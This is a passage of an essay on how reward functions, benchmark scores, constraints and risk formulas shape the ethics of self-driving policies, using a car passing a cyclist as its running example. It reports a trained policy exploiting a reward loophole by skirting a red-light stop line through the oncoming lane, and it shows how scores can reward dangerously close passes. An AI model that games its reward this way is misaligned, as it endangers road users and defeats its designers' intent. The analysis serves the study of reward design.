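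A close pass incurs no penalty unless the car touches the cyclist. Training encourages the policy to leave room only to the extent that passing closer makes contact more likely. If anything, the lane terms discourage leaving room, because they favour staying near the centre of the lane and penalise driving against its direction.

These rewards treat speed limits very differently. *Pictura* (2026) adds a speeding penalty that GigaFlow lacks, but only when a vehicle exceeds the limit by more than 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. *TerraZero* (2026) samples speed limits for simulated pedestrians and cyclists but disables that setting for vehicles. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) penalises driving above a limit drawn at random from 5 to 50 m/s, so some simulated drivers may do 180 km/h without penalty. Even without such a penalty, GigaFlow's policy scored 99.9 out of 100 for speed-limit compliance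 on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, perhaps because the simulator caps how fast each vehicle can go.

Omitting other terms from the reward does more damage. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no reward for yielding. The policy stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crosswalk in front of them in 15 percent of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one of another 63 scenarios.

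The car could avoid the red-light penalty by driving around the simulated stop line through the oncoming lane, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The penalty therefore discouraged crossing the line on red rather than entering the junction on red. Of 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, about 16 percent were of this kind. Most of the rest arose because the test simulator defined the offence differently. GigaFlow's policy rarely ran red lights under what appears to be a very similar penalty, so the loophole doesn't always do this much harm, and Sisask and colleagues cannot fully explain the difference.

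Self-play can also produce driving conventions that work among copies of the policy but not among people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call these "alien driving conventions" in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They pull the policy towards human habits by adding a secondary objective based on 30 minutes of human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) gets its human-like signal from a large reference model instead. Both methods reintroduce some of the recorded drivers' norms, including any bad ones.

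### Fine-tuning on scores and preferences

Fine-tuning further trains a policy that can already drive. After the imitation stage, Dagda and colleagues sample a group of possible actions in each situation, project each one a short way ahead, and check it against rules based on the UK Highway Code. The rules cover speed for the conditions, following distance and priority for other road users. An action scores +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for rules kept, minus the squared distance from the expert's action. On held-out simulator data, the share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 percent.

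None of the rules covers the gap to leave when overtaking. The rules are also terms in a reward, so the imitation term can outweigh them. When three rules apply, fixing one breach adds about 0.68 points. If the expert was at full throttle and only releasing it completely would fix the breach, deviating from the expert subtracts 1 point, so the policy gets a higher reward by copying the expert. This is an extreme case, but readers can't tell from the description "rule compliance minus deviation from the expert" when imitation will outweigh compliance.

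Direct preference optimisation works from pairs of outputs for the same situation, with one marked as better. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the better trajectory, l is the worse one, π₀ is the policy before fine-tuning, and β controls how strongly the new policy is held to the old one. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising the loss makes the better trajectory more likely relative to the worse one. *DriveDPO* (2025) applies this kind of training to safety. Whoever or whatever ranks the pairs determines the norm the policy learns. The ranker may be a scoring program or a person, and asking people about moral choices raises further problems. In this basic form, the loss also ignores how much worse the rejected trajectory was, so a pass five centimetres too close and a collision both count only as "worse".

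*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a final training stage that uses learning from human feedback and from rewards that a program can verify. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 adds reinforcement learning to make the car's movement match its written reasoning. This should make the explanations more trustworthy, but it doesn't ensure safe driving, because the car could plan a tight pass in its written reasoning and then carry it out.

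### The NAVSIM score

Benchmarks influence policies too, because developers use them to choose between designs and sometimes to train. NAVSIM is a widely used one built from real recorded drives, with about 12,000 test samples. The planner gets camera images and laser scans and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The first version gives each scene this score, as set out in *PlanWAM* (2026):

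PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

According to *CodeWAM* (2026), NC ("no at-fault collisions") is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits an object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays within the drivable area and otherwise 0. A zero in either makes the whole score zero. Among the terms in brackets, a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. TTC is 1 if the car keeps a minimum time to collision, EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. Because TTC and EP have the same weight, coming dangerously close to a collision lowers the score no more than failing to move.

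The second version, as *SimWAM* (2026) gives it, adds gates for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC):

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC are two measures of comfort.

Under the first version, the car behind the cyclist can get full marks for passing straight ahead within its lane, 30 centimetres from the cyclist. The cars and cyclist don't collide, and the time-to-collision check assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and heading, as *MORE* (2026) explains, so a car moving parallel to the cyclist isn't on a collision course. In four seconds, the car covers 20 metres if it follows the cyclist at 18 km/h and 56 metres if it passes at 50 km/h. NAVSIM measures progress against a reference planner. If that planner would have covered the 56 metres, following the cyclist gets 0.36 for progress and 73 points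 out of 100 overall. If the planner would have followed too, following gets full marks.

Giving the cyclist proper room can score even lower under the second version. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the driving-direction term falls to 0.5 after 2 metres of wrong-way travel and to 0 after 6 metres, which a car covers in less than half a second at 50 km/h. A wide pass in a long, safe gap would therefore score zero if the benchmark counts the car as in the oncoming lane, while the 30-centimetre pass could still score 100. However, if the human driver in the recording scored 0 on a term, the benchmark sets that term to 1 for the planner. This makes sense when a parked lorry forced the driver over the line, but it also means the planner loses no points in that scene for whatever the recorded driver did wrong.

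Only at-fault collisions count because the other vehicles in the simulation don't react, so a recorded car may drive into the back of a planned car that has slowed down. *TreeIRL* (2025), which presents a planner tested on public roads in Las Vegas, treats rear collisions in this kind of simulation as a sign of slow driving. Penalising them would discourage braking. But the rule assumes that a program can determine fault from positions and speeds, and that the car has done nothing wrong if someone else caused the collision. The second assumption conflicts with the duty of care that Gerdes defends, which covers even a cyclist who swerves into the car's lane. If the program classifies the cyclist as at fault, the planner keeps its full collision score even if it did nothing to avoid the crash.

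Each gate also affects only its own scene's score, and the benchmark averages those scores. Hitting a pedestrian in one more scene out of 100 therefore lowers a planner's average by at most one point, which it can recover by making 2.4 percentage points more progress in each of the other 99. Benchmarks also differ in what they penalise. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that the CARLA simulator penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, whereas nuPlan does not penalise running red lights and strongly rewards progress.

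### Finding the hidden exchange rates

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for faults in a reward function that can be applied without knowing the learning algorithm. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway through its trip. Any sensible person would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the total rewards for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the car that crashed received a higher total reward than the parked car.

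A further check finds the risk at which a reward makes driving and staying parked equally good. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the chance of a crash, this indifference point satisfies

G(parked) = (1 − p) · G(arrival) + p · G(crash)

Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision and compared it with American drivers. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would still approve a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

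Suppose arrival earns 25 points, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist costs 15, and not setting out earns 0. The expected value of a trip is

25(1 − p) − 15p = 25 − 40p

This is positive for any p below 0.625, so on these terms alone, the trip is worth making unless the chance of hitting someone is at least 62.5 percent. If the trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, a 62.5 percent chance means one collision for every 11 kilometres driven. The penalty would have to be about 25 million to lower the break-even probability to one in a million. The numbers come from EthicAR, a published research system, but the calculation does not describe how EthicAR behaves, because its reward has other terms and it has a separate cost limit.

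Developers have reason to avoid huge crash penalties, because a policy crashes constantly early in training and may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value.

A reward that penalises collisions lightly doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous driver. Counting only the goal and collision terms, GigaFlow's safest settings would make it worth risking an 18 percent chance of a collision at 50 km/h to reach one waypoint. Yet the policy almost never crashed in simulation, presumably because it could nearly always reach the waypoint without taking that risk. How the reward weighs progress against collisions matters most when driving safely means losing time, such as several minutes behind a cyclist.

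Learning algorithms also usually penalise waiting implicitly by discounting later rewards, an effect that Knox and colleagues leave out of their calculation. GigaFlow multiplies future reward by 0.999 for each 0.3-second step, so a one-minute wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 18 percent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues knew that discounting makes a policy favour earlier rewards, and they kept simulated red lights to ten seconds or less so that the policy would not gain by running them.

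Knox and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, rather than the outcomes that matter. Some penalised overlapping the opposite lane, for example, which would discourage a wide pass around a cyclist. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This hides mistakes, because a reward tuned until one policy looks good may fail with longer training or on other roads.

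Later work has responded to parts of this criticism. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that reward design receives too little attention, and argues that the same limitations affect the objectives in modular, hand-built systems. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a penalty for insufficient clearance from obstacles and vehicles, so a near miss lowers the reward. This seems the most direct remedy for close passes going unpenalised, if developers extend it to cyclists.

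*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely a reward's ranking of trips or other behaviour matches a person's. In a study with 11 participants, those who had the measure reported less mental effort and more often picked rewards that improved the policy. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used it to help people tune rewards, though these people still went through 40 rounds of changes. The measure is limited by the rankings people provide. If nobody ranks a wide pass above a tight one, a reward that ignores passing distance can still match their rankings perfectly.

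### What companies disclose

Apple published GigaFlow's reward table and safe settings, so outsiders can do this arithmetic, but that policy drove only in simulation. NVIDIA has published papers describing Alpamayo's architecture and training stages. They show what kind of data and feedback shaped the model, but a carmaker that builds on it could train it further.

Company announcements tend to be less specific. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that its SuperDrive software learns through self-play and proposes several trajectories, which a separate layer called Guardrails then screens with collision checks and "other fundamental constraints". A hard check like this can stop a manoeuvre that the reward would allow. But the announcement doesn't show whether passing a cyclist at 50 centimetres fails the check, or how the policy weighs the cyclist's space against a delay.

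None of these publications sets out the full objective of a vehicle in ordinary service, including its weights, discount rate and rules for choosing training data. Academic papers have often left out such details too. Knox and colleagues studied ten closely and found only one that gave its reward, discount, time step and stopping conditions in full. They had to write to the researchers for the missing details. Regulators have mostly asked for results rather than objectives. In 2021, California required companies to report collisions and how far their cars drove between disengagements, which occur when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. These figures can show that a fleet rarely crashes. To find out how its cars trade off a cyclist's space against delay, an outsider would have to measure how closely they pass cyclists and how long they wait before passing.

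## Writing an ethical norm as a cost or as a constraint

Published reward functions for driving assign a weight to nearly everything, including collisions. Gerdes and Thornton argue that some norms should not be traded off against other goals. They compare cost functions in control engineering, which weigh outcomes against one another, to consequentialism, and constraints, which rule options out, to duties in deontological ethics. An engineer could penalize hitting a pedestrian a million times more than jerking the steering wheel, but Gerdes and Thornton think it makes more sense to require the car to avoid the pedestrian however abruptly it has to steer.

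Their own design treats collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic laws as costs. Avoiding pedestrians and cyclists ranks above avoiding other vehicles, which ranks above avoiding objects. The constraint applies to collisions rather than injuries. A literal ban on harm could backfire. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Goodall imagines a car that won't brake before a crash because braking would give its passengers whiplash.

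### The cyclist written both ways

Suppose the solid line ends some way ahead. The car can follow the cyclist until then and pass with 1.5 metres of room, or squeeze past now at 0.9 metres. In the cost version, it minimises

J = t + 50s

Here t is the delay in seconds and s is the shortfall, in metres, from a passing gap of 1.5 metres. Squeezing past adds a penalty of 50 × 0.6 = 30 points, so the car waits if the line ends in 20 seconds but squeezes past if it ends in 40. In the constraint version, the car minimises t subject to s = 0, so it waits even if the line continues for ten minutes.

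Now suppose there is also a gap in the oncoming traffic, so the car could cross the line at once and leave the full 1.5 metres. If the line is a cost, crossing it costs 20 points. With a 40-second wait as the alternative, the result depends on how the engineer wrote each norm:

| Passing distance | Solid line | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cost | Crosses the line and leaves 1.5 m (20 points) |
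| Constraint | Cost | Crosses the line and leaves 1.5 m (20 points) |
| Cost | Constraint | Squeezes past at 0.9 m (30 points) |
| Constraint | Constraint | Follows for 40 seconds (40 points) |

If a developer makes the traffic law a strict constraint but leaves the cyclist's space as a cost, the vehicle will pass close to the cyclist. Making one norm absolute can cause the vehicle to violate another that is still written as a cost. Gerdes and Thornton's design is closest to the second row, but their constraint forbids only contact, so an engineer would have to add the passing distance to it.

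Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car whose lane is blocked by an obstacle. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, the car stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind it. With soft constraints, it could go round through the oncoming lane or along the shoulder, whichever had the lower cost. The form of the penalty also affects how much room the car leaves. New Atlas, reporting on Thornton's work at Stanford, describes a car that minimises its law-breaking by passing as close as possible to the obstacle. If the obstacle is a cyclist, a penalty that grows with every centimetre over the line makes the car pass closer to the cyclist. A fixed penalty for crossing doesn't have this effect.

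In Gerdes's later, stricter view, traffic law is a constraint too. The planner that D'Amato and colleagues outline relaxes its constraints in stages, starting with ride comfort. If someone then comes too close, the car may temporarily lose its safety margin to that person, but not to anyone else. The planner relaxes explicit traffic rules last, and only to avoid an imminent collision. D'Amato and colleagues accept that this may reduce mobility, and want developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with regulators.

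### When no option satisfies every constraint

Each added constraint makes it more likely that no trajectory satisfies them all. Suppose an engineer requires 1.5 metres of clearance, bans crossing the line and forbids holding up traffic for more than a minute. If the line continues for ten minutes of driving, the problem is infeasible, so the optimiser has no trajectory to return.

Gerdes and Thornton's remedy is a slack variable, which lets the car break a constraint at a price. With passing distance d and slack σ, the car solves

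minimise t + wσ subject to d + σ ≥ 1.5 and σ ≥ 0

The car now has an option whenever the other constraints allow one. But σ is the number of metres by which the pass falls short, so this is the cost version with w in place of 50. Whether it still works like a constraint depends on the size of w and the shape of the penalty.

If the penalty is proportional to the shortfall, the car keeps the full distance whenever it can, as long as the penalty per metre is above a threshold. In the example with a 40-second wait, the threshold is 40 / 0.6, or about 67 points per metre. For a ten-minute wait, it is 1,000. The car is therefore guaranteed to keep the full distance, where possible, only for delays up to the longest one the engineer allowed for.

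A squared penalty, wσ², gives no such guarantee at any weight. Suppose the car passes four seconds sooner for each metre of room it gives up. A proportional penalty above 4 points per metre keeps the full 1.5 metres. A squared penalty with w = 50 leaves the car 4 centimetres short, and even w = 500 leaves it 4 millimetres short, because very small violations add almost no penalty.

Engineers use squared penalties anyway because they are easier to compute with. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics that sorts its rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are hard constraints. Even collision avoidance has a slack variable, so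 the planner could in principle accept a small breach of safety for a large enough gain in comfort. The planner took a median of 28 milliseconds to find a trajectory. It also records how far it relaxed each rule, which lets engineers review such trade-offs afterwards but doesn't prevent them.

Raising the weights much further causes other problems. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt or extreme steering. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous penalty dominates the decision however unlikely it is. Suppose a collision costs 10 million points and the perception software assigns a shadow a 1-in-100,000 chance of being a pedestrian. The expected cost of driving through the shadow is 100 points, so the car would accept up to 100 seconds of delay to avoid it.

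### Strict rankings

A strict ranking, or lexicographic order, does without exchange rates. The car first finds the options that violate the top norm least, then picks from these the ones that violate the next norm least, and considers travel time only at the end. Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, define the step for two sets of options, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ has priority:

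choose the z in Z₁ with the smallest V₂(z)

V₂ measures how far an option lies outside Z₂. If some options lie in both Z₁ and Z₂, the result is the same as with ordinary constraints. If none do, the car still has an option, provided Z₁ isn't empty. A gain at a lower priority level never justifies a violation at a higher one.

This guarantee can be too strong. If the top norm is "minimise the risk to the cyclist", the car will never pass, because hanging back is always at least slightly safer. Lower norms matter only among options that tie on the higher ones, and two manoeuvres almost never carry exactly the same risk. The engineer has to rank limits instead of quantities to minimise. If the top norm is "leave at least 1.5 metres", passing at 1.5 metres and waiting both satisfy it, so travel time can decide between them.

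A strict ranking also takes more computing, since each level needs its own optimisation. Arnström and Garofalo's solver handled six levels of conflicting constraints in real time, but it requires linear constraints. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) describes a controller that relaxes constraints from the lowest priority upwards, using neural networks to predict whether each relaxation makes the problem solvable. The designer has to list the possible relaxations in advance, and a wrong prediction could presumably make the controller relax constraints more than necessary.

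*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly which weights reproduce the ranking. The usual advice is to make each level's weight much larger than the next level's, for instance 100:10:1. But in nine of the eleven types of driving scene calibrated in the paper, the right weights were nearly equal or about 2:1:1. The right weights at one moment were typically wrong by the next sampled moment, and no single set worked throughout a scene.

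Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner with a strict ranking took a median of 10.85 seconds per step in one set of tests, compared with 1.14 seconds for a weighted sum. Both are unoptimised prototypes and far too slow to drive a car. In a separate comparison, the strict ranking eliminated simulated overlaps with other vehicles in six of the seven scenarios where an older planner had them, but violations of comfort rules rose by a median of nearly 600 percent. Hajieghrary and colleagues also note that following the ranking at every moment doesn't guarantee the best result for the whole drive.

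### Filters and cars that never move

A run-time filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces a forbidden one before the car carries it out. PlusAI's Guardrails layer does something similar for whole trajectories. The filter blocks every action it recognises as forbidden, whatever the policy learned, so developers can add it to a neural network they don't understand. The filter needs accurate perception and at least one allowed action, and there may be none once the car is beside the cyclist.

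Filtering alone also doesn't teach a policy to avoid what the filter blocks. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports an experiment in which a filter kept an agent out of certain states while the agent trained on reward alone. The agent never learned to avoid those states, and its probability of meeting the obligation did not rise. A driving policy trained this way might keep proposing close passes, and would make them if the filter failed.

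A filter can also be too cautious. If it blocks every action that could lead to contact under any physically possible movement by another road user, it will forbid passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres, because the cyclist could swerve two metres, and it will stop the car for anyone standing at the kerb. A car can satisfy nearly every prohibition on endangering others by staying parked, so prohibitions need to be paired with a cost term for delay or a duty to make progress. D'Amato and colleagues base the car's safety margin on the *reasonable* actions of other road users. They argue that a margin designed for extreme manoeuvres could make the car less safe, because the planner might reject a swerve that would have avoided a crash.

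### Deriving constraints from action plans

These methods enforce a constraint once someone has chosen it. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) notes a standard objection to deontological theories, that they cannot justify the particular constraints they impose. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, try to derive constraints from consistency alone. They judge an action plan, which has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and require it to pass three tests:

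- Generalisation: the agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way and the reasons would still apply. Using an ambulance's siren on every trip fails if drivers would then start to ignore sirens.
- Autonomy: the plan doesn't conflict with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans are compatible if the agent can rationally believe that both actions could happen together, or that the reasons for them could never both apply.
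- Utility: among plans that pass the other two tests, the agent can rationally believe that this one does the most good overall.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives an example in which a pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows close behind. Braking might cause a rear-end crash, but the driver can rationally believe that the car behind may stop in time, "even if this is improbable", so braking is compatible with the other driver's plans. Not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which is incompatible with almost anything the pedestrian plans to do. Only braking passes this test of compatibility with other people's plans, so the driver must brake.

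The argument requires only the belief that each person has some ethical plan that an injury would ruin. Even a pedestrian who ran out recklessly presumably has one. The beliefs about physics matter much more, because the autonomy test distinguishes only between possible and impossible. Suppose the pedestrian has a 1 percent chance of leaping clear. The driver can then rationally believe that not braking is compatible with the pedestrian's plans, so both options pass the autonomy test and the utility test decides between them. If not braking were certain to injure the pedestrian and braking were certain to injure the driver behind, both options would fail. A car's sensors practically never give a probability of exactly zero or one, so the autonomy test would seldom settle a real case.

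The result of the autonomy test then depends on which plans the designer attributes to people. If the cyclist's plan is just to ride home, passing at 0.9 metres satisfies the test, because contact is unlikely. If the plan also includes swerving a metre to avoid a pothole, the same pass fails, because the car can't rule out a pothole. But a plan to swerve two metres if a dog runs out would forbid passing at 1.5 metres as well. The principle doesn't settle which of these contingency plans count, so the designer's choice determines the passing distance.

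The generalisation test may work better here. If every driver squeezed past cyclists whenever it saved time, cyclists might ride in the middle of the lane to prevent it, and the plan would fail because drivers could no longer squeeze past. This result depends on an assumption about how cyclists would respond, which researchers could study. If cyclists simply put up with close passes, however, the plan would pass the test, and that seems like a poor reason to allow it.

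The tests are also hard to apply to learned policies, because they examine the reasons for an action and a neural network's output doesn't include reasons. Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of written rules, though they suggest that developers could also extract approximate rules from a trained network and check those. The tests therefore seem more useful for reviewing a proposed constraint than for training a policy.

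### Does the form reveal the ethics?

Gerdes and Thornton's parallel has some mathematical basis. *Bounded Morality* (2026) represents rule-based ethics by giving an agent a score equal to the sum of its utilities over time if it keeps every rule, and minus infinity if it breaks one. No finite gain can make up for breaking a rule, which is roughly what people mean when they call a duty absolute.

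But an engineer's choice of a constraint isn't enough to identify the moral theory behind it, because the same constraint can rest on different reasons. A consequentialist might require 1.5 metres as a rule of thumb, because cars predict swerves badly and would do more harm if they recalculated the best distance for each cyclist. Makarova and Abbas base their constraints on a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, and Kim and colleagues turn maximising utility into a duty. Someone who believes in duties can also use costs, as Svegliato and colleagues do when they attach penalties to neglected duties.

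The two forms can behave differently when the stakes change. For a single scene, an engineer can often find a penalty for passing close to a cyclist that leads the car to keep the same distance as it would under a fixed limit. Training methods that use Lagrange multipliers rely on this when they adjust the penalty during training. If the possible time saving then doubles, the car with the penalty may move closer to the cyclist, while the car with the limit won't. Engineers can decide whether a larger time saving should allow a closer pass without settling the dispute between consequentialism and deontology.

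Radiation protection combines both forms. According to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Goodall cites, it weighs overall benefits and harms but also limits the dose that any individual may receive. Driving norms about danger need a similar limit, because no car can pass a cyclist with zero risk. "Do not endanger the cyclist" has to become something like "keep the probability of contact below one in a million". A fleet that makes a million passes a day could then hit about one cyclist a day and stay within its limit. At one in ten million, it could hit one every ten days, but its cars would wait longer for a safe gap. Whoever chooses between these limits has to weigh injuries to cyclists against delays to everyone else. Once the limit is set, the constraint stops the car from repeating that trade-off whenever its passenger is late.

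## Formulas for sharing risk among road users

A limit on risk rules out the most dangerous manoeuvres but usually leaves several others. The car behind the cyclist might have dozens of trajectories within its limits, and they divide the danger differently among the cyclist, the oncoming driver and the passenger. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that chooses among such trajectories with an explicit formula. A neural network predicts how other people will move, but the rest is hand-written, so an engineer can read every weight in the formula. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the planner in more detail and tests it further.

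The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different sideways shifts with different target speeds, and calculates every road user's risk on each one.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It takes the best level that contains any trajectories and gives each of them a cost.
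4. It drives the trajectory with the lowest cost.

### From predicted positions to risk

For each moment, the network predicts a most likely position for each road user and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The collision probability p is the share of that spread that falls where the car would be. The bell shape doesn't account for kerbs and walls, so it puts some probability in places the cyclist can't reach, which Geisslinger concedes makes p too low. p also excludes errors in detecting or locating people.

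To estimate harm, the planner first works out how much a collision would change each party's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two road users' directions of travel. The square root gives their relative speed. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist who is riding in the same direction at 18 km/h and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. Their relative speed is 32 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

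A second formula turns the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted c₀, c₁ and c_area to American crash records, with separate values for people inside a vehicle and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The value of c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. Crashes on the driver's side looked worse in the records because the driver's seat is more often occupied, so the model treats the two sides alike. H is the probability that the person suffers at least a "serious" injury, which is grade 3 of 6 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

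A person's risk on trajectory u is then

R(u) = max over t of [p(u, t) × H(u, t)]

This takes the most dangerous moment t and doesn't add up the moments, because a car that overlaps the cyclist at one moment will probably still overlap a tenth of a second later, and adding would count one crash several times. The car's occupants could collide with several different road users, so for them the planner combines the separate risks R₁, R₂ and so on when it checks the limit:

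R_car = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…

### The maximum acceptable risk

The limit, R_max, is meant to prevent manoeuvres that impose a risk nobody should have to accept for the sake of a quicker trip. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with oncoming lorries. Without a limit, the car overtook, because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the penalty for the risk. With R_max set to 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million), it stayed behind, even though the planner had no rule about overtaking or passing distance.

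When every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner stops applying it and compares all of them on risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time.

Neither publication recommends a value for R_max. Geisslinger tried four values in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Total harm (H summed over all collisions) fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 at 10⁻⁵, then rose to 12.73 at 10⁻⁶. The other vehicles in the simulation don't react, so a car that holds back may get hit from behind. The best value in this simulation, 10⁻⁵, would be far too loose for real roads. If 100 cars pass a cyclist each day and each imposes the maximum allowed risk, the cyclist has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious injury every day. A limit of 10⁻⁷ lowers that daily chance to 1 in 100,000, but it would also forbid a wide pass with a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

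The two-second horizon is also too short. Geisslinger found that one second was not enough to assess overtaking, but even two seconds doesn't cover passing the cyclist, which takes about 3.4 seconds at 50 km/h. An oncoming car that would arrive in the third second adds nothing to the calculated risk when the planner decides to pull out. By the time the calculation includes that car, the autonomous vehicle may be almost level with the cyclist.

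### Four principles in one cost

The total cost of a valid trajectory is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost, which measures lost progress. The risk cost combines four principles. In the formulas below, Rᵢ and Hᵢ are the risk and harm for person i, and n is the number of people.

- Average risk, which the planner's designers call the Bayes principle: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.
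- Equality: J_E is the average of the differences |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people.
- Worst harm, or maximin: J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ. This ignores probability. Because H is below 1, an exponent γ above 1 shrinks the term to about the size of the others.
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ. The number rᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1 and expresses how far person i is responsible for the danger.

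Each w below is a weight, and the risk cost is

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·J_R

The last term makes the planner give less weight to a responsible person's risk. The 2022 preprint prints this term as w_B·J_B, which must be a misprint, because it would cancel the first term and remove average risk from the formula. The accompanying text describes J_R, as does the formula in Geisslinger's dissertation.

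The dissertation also divides the term by n, which the preprint doesn't. Suppose there are three people (n = 3) and the cyclist has r = 0.5. The average includes a third of the cyclist's risk, but the undivided term subtracts half of it, so the planner could lower its cost by endangering the cyclist. With the division, the term subtracts only a sixth, so the cyclist's risk still adds to the cost.

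*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reuses the first three terms to train a driving policy.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the risk to its own occupants, and a standard one, which leaves risk out of its cost function. The ethical planner gave the principles equal weights. All three drove 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and hand-made traffic scenes. Judged by the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner put much less risk on people outside the car than the selfish planner did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, and about the same risk on its own occupants.

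Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm, taken from an online survey. He also ran planners that each used only one principle. The table shows the total harm in each group, so a value of 15 corresponds to roughly 15 serious injuries. The figures for other motorists are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

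| Planner | Car's occupants | Other motorists | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (mixed weights) | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Considering risk at all accounts for most of the reduction in total harm, since even the selfish planner nearly halves it. Moving from the selfish to the ethical planner barely changes the total but cuts harm to vulnerable road users by more than half. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the car's occupants, but other motorists take on about twice as much of it as the occupants do (1.07 compared with 0.51). For a selfish planner, avoiding other vehicles matters more than avoiding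 cyclists, because hitting a vehicle is more likely to hurt the car's own occupants.

The results give little support for mixing principles. The planner that used only average risk did about as well as the mixture for vulnerable road users and slightly better for everyone else. The planner that used only the worst-harm principle, which is meant to protect those who are worst off, caused more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as the average-risk planner did.

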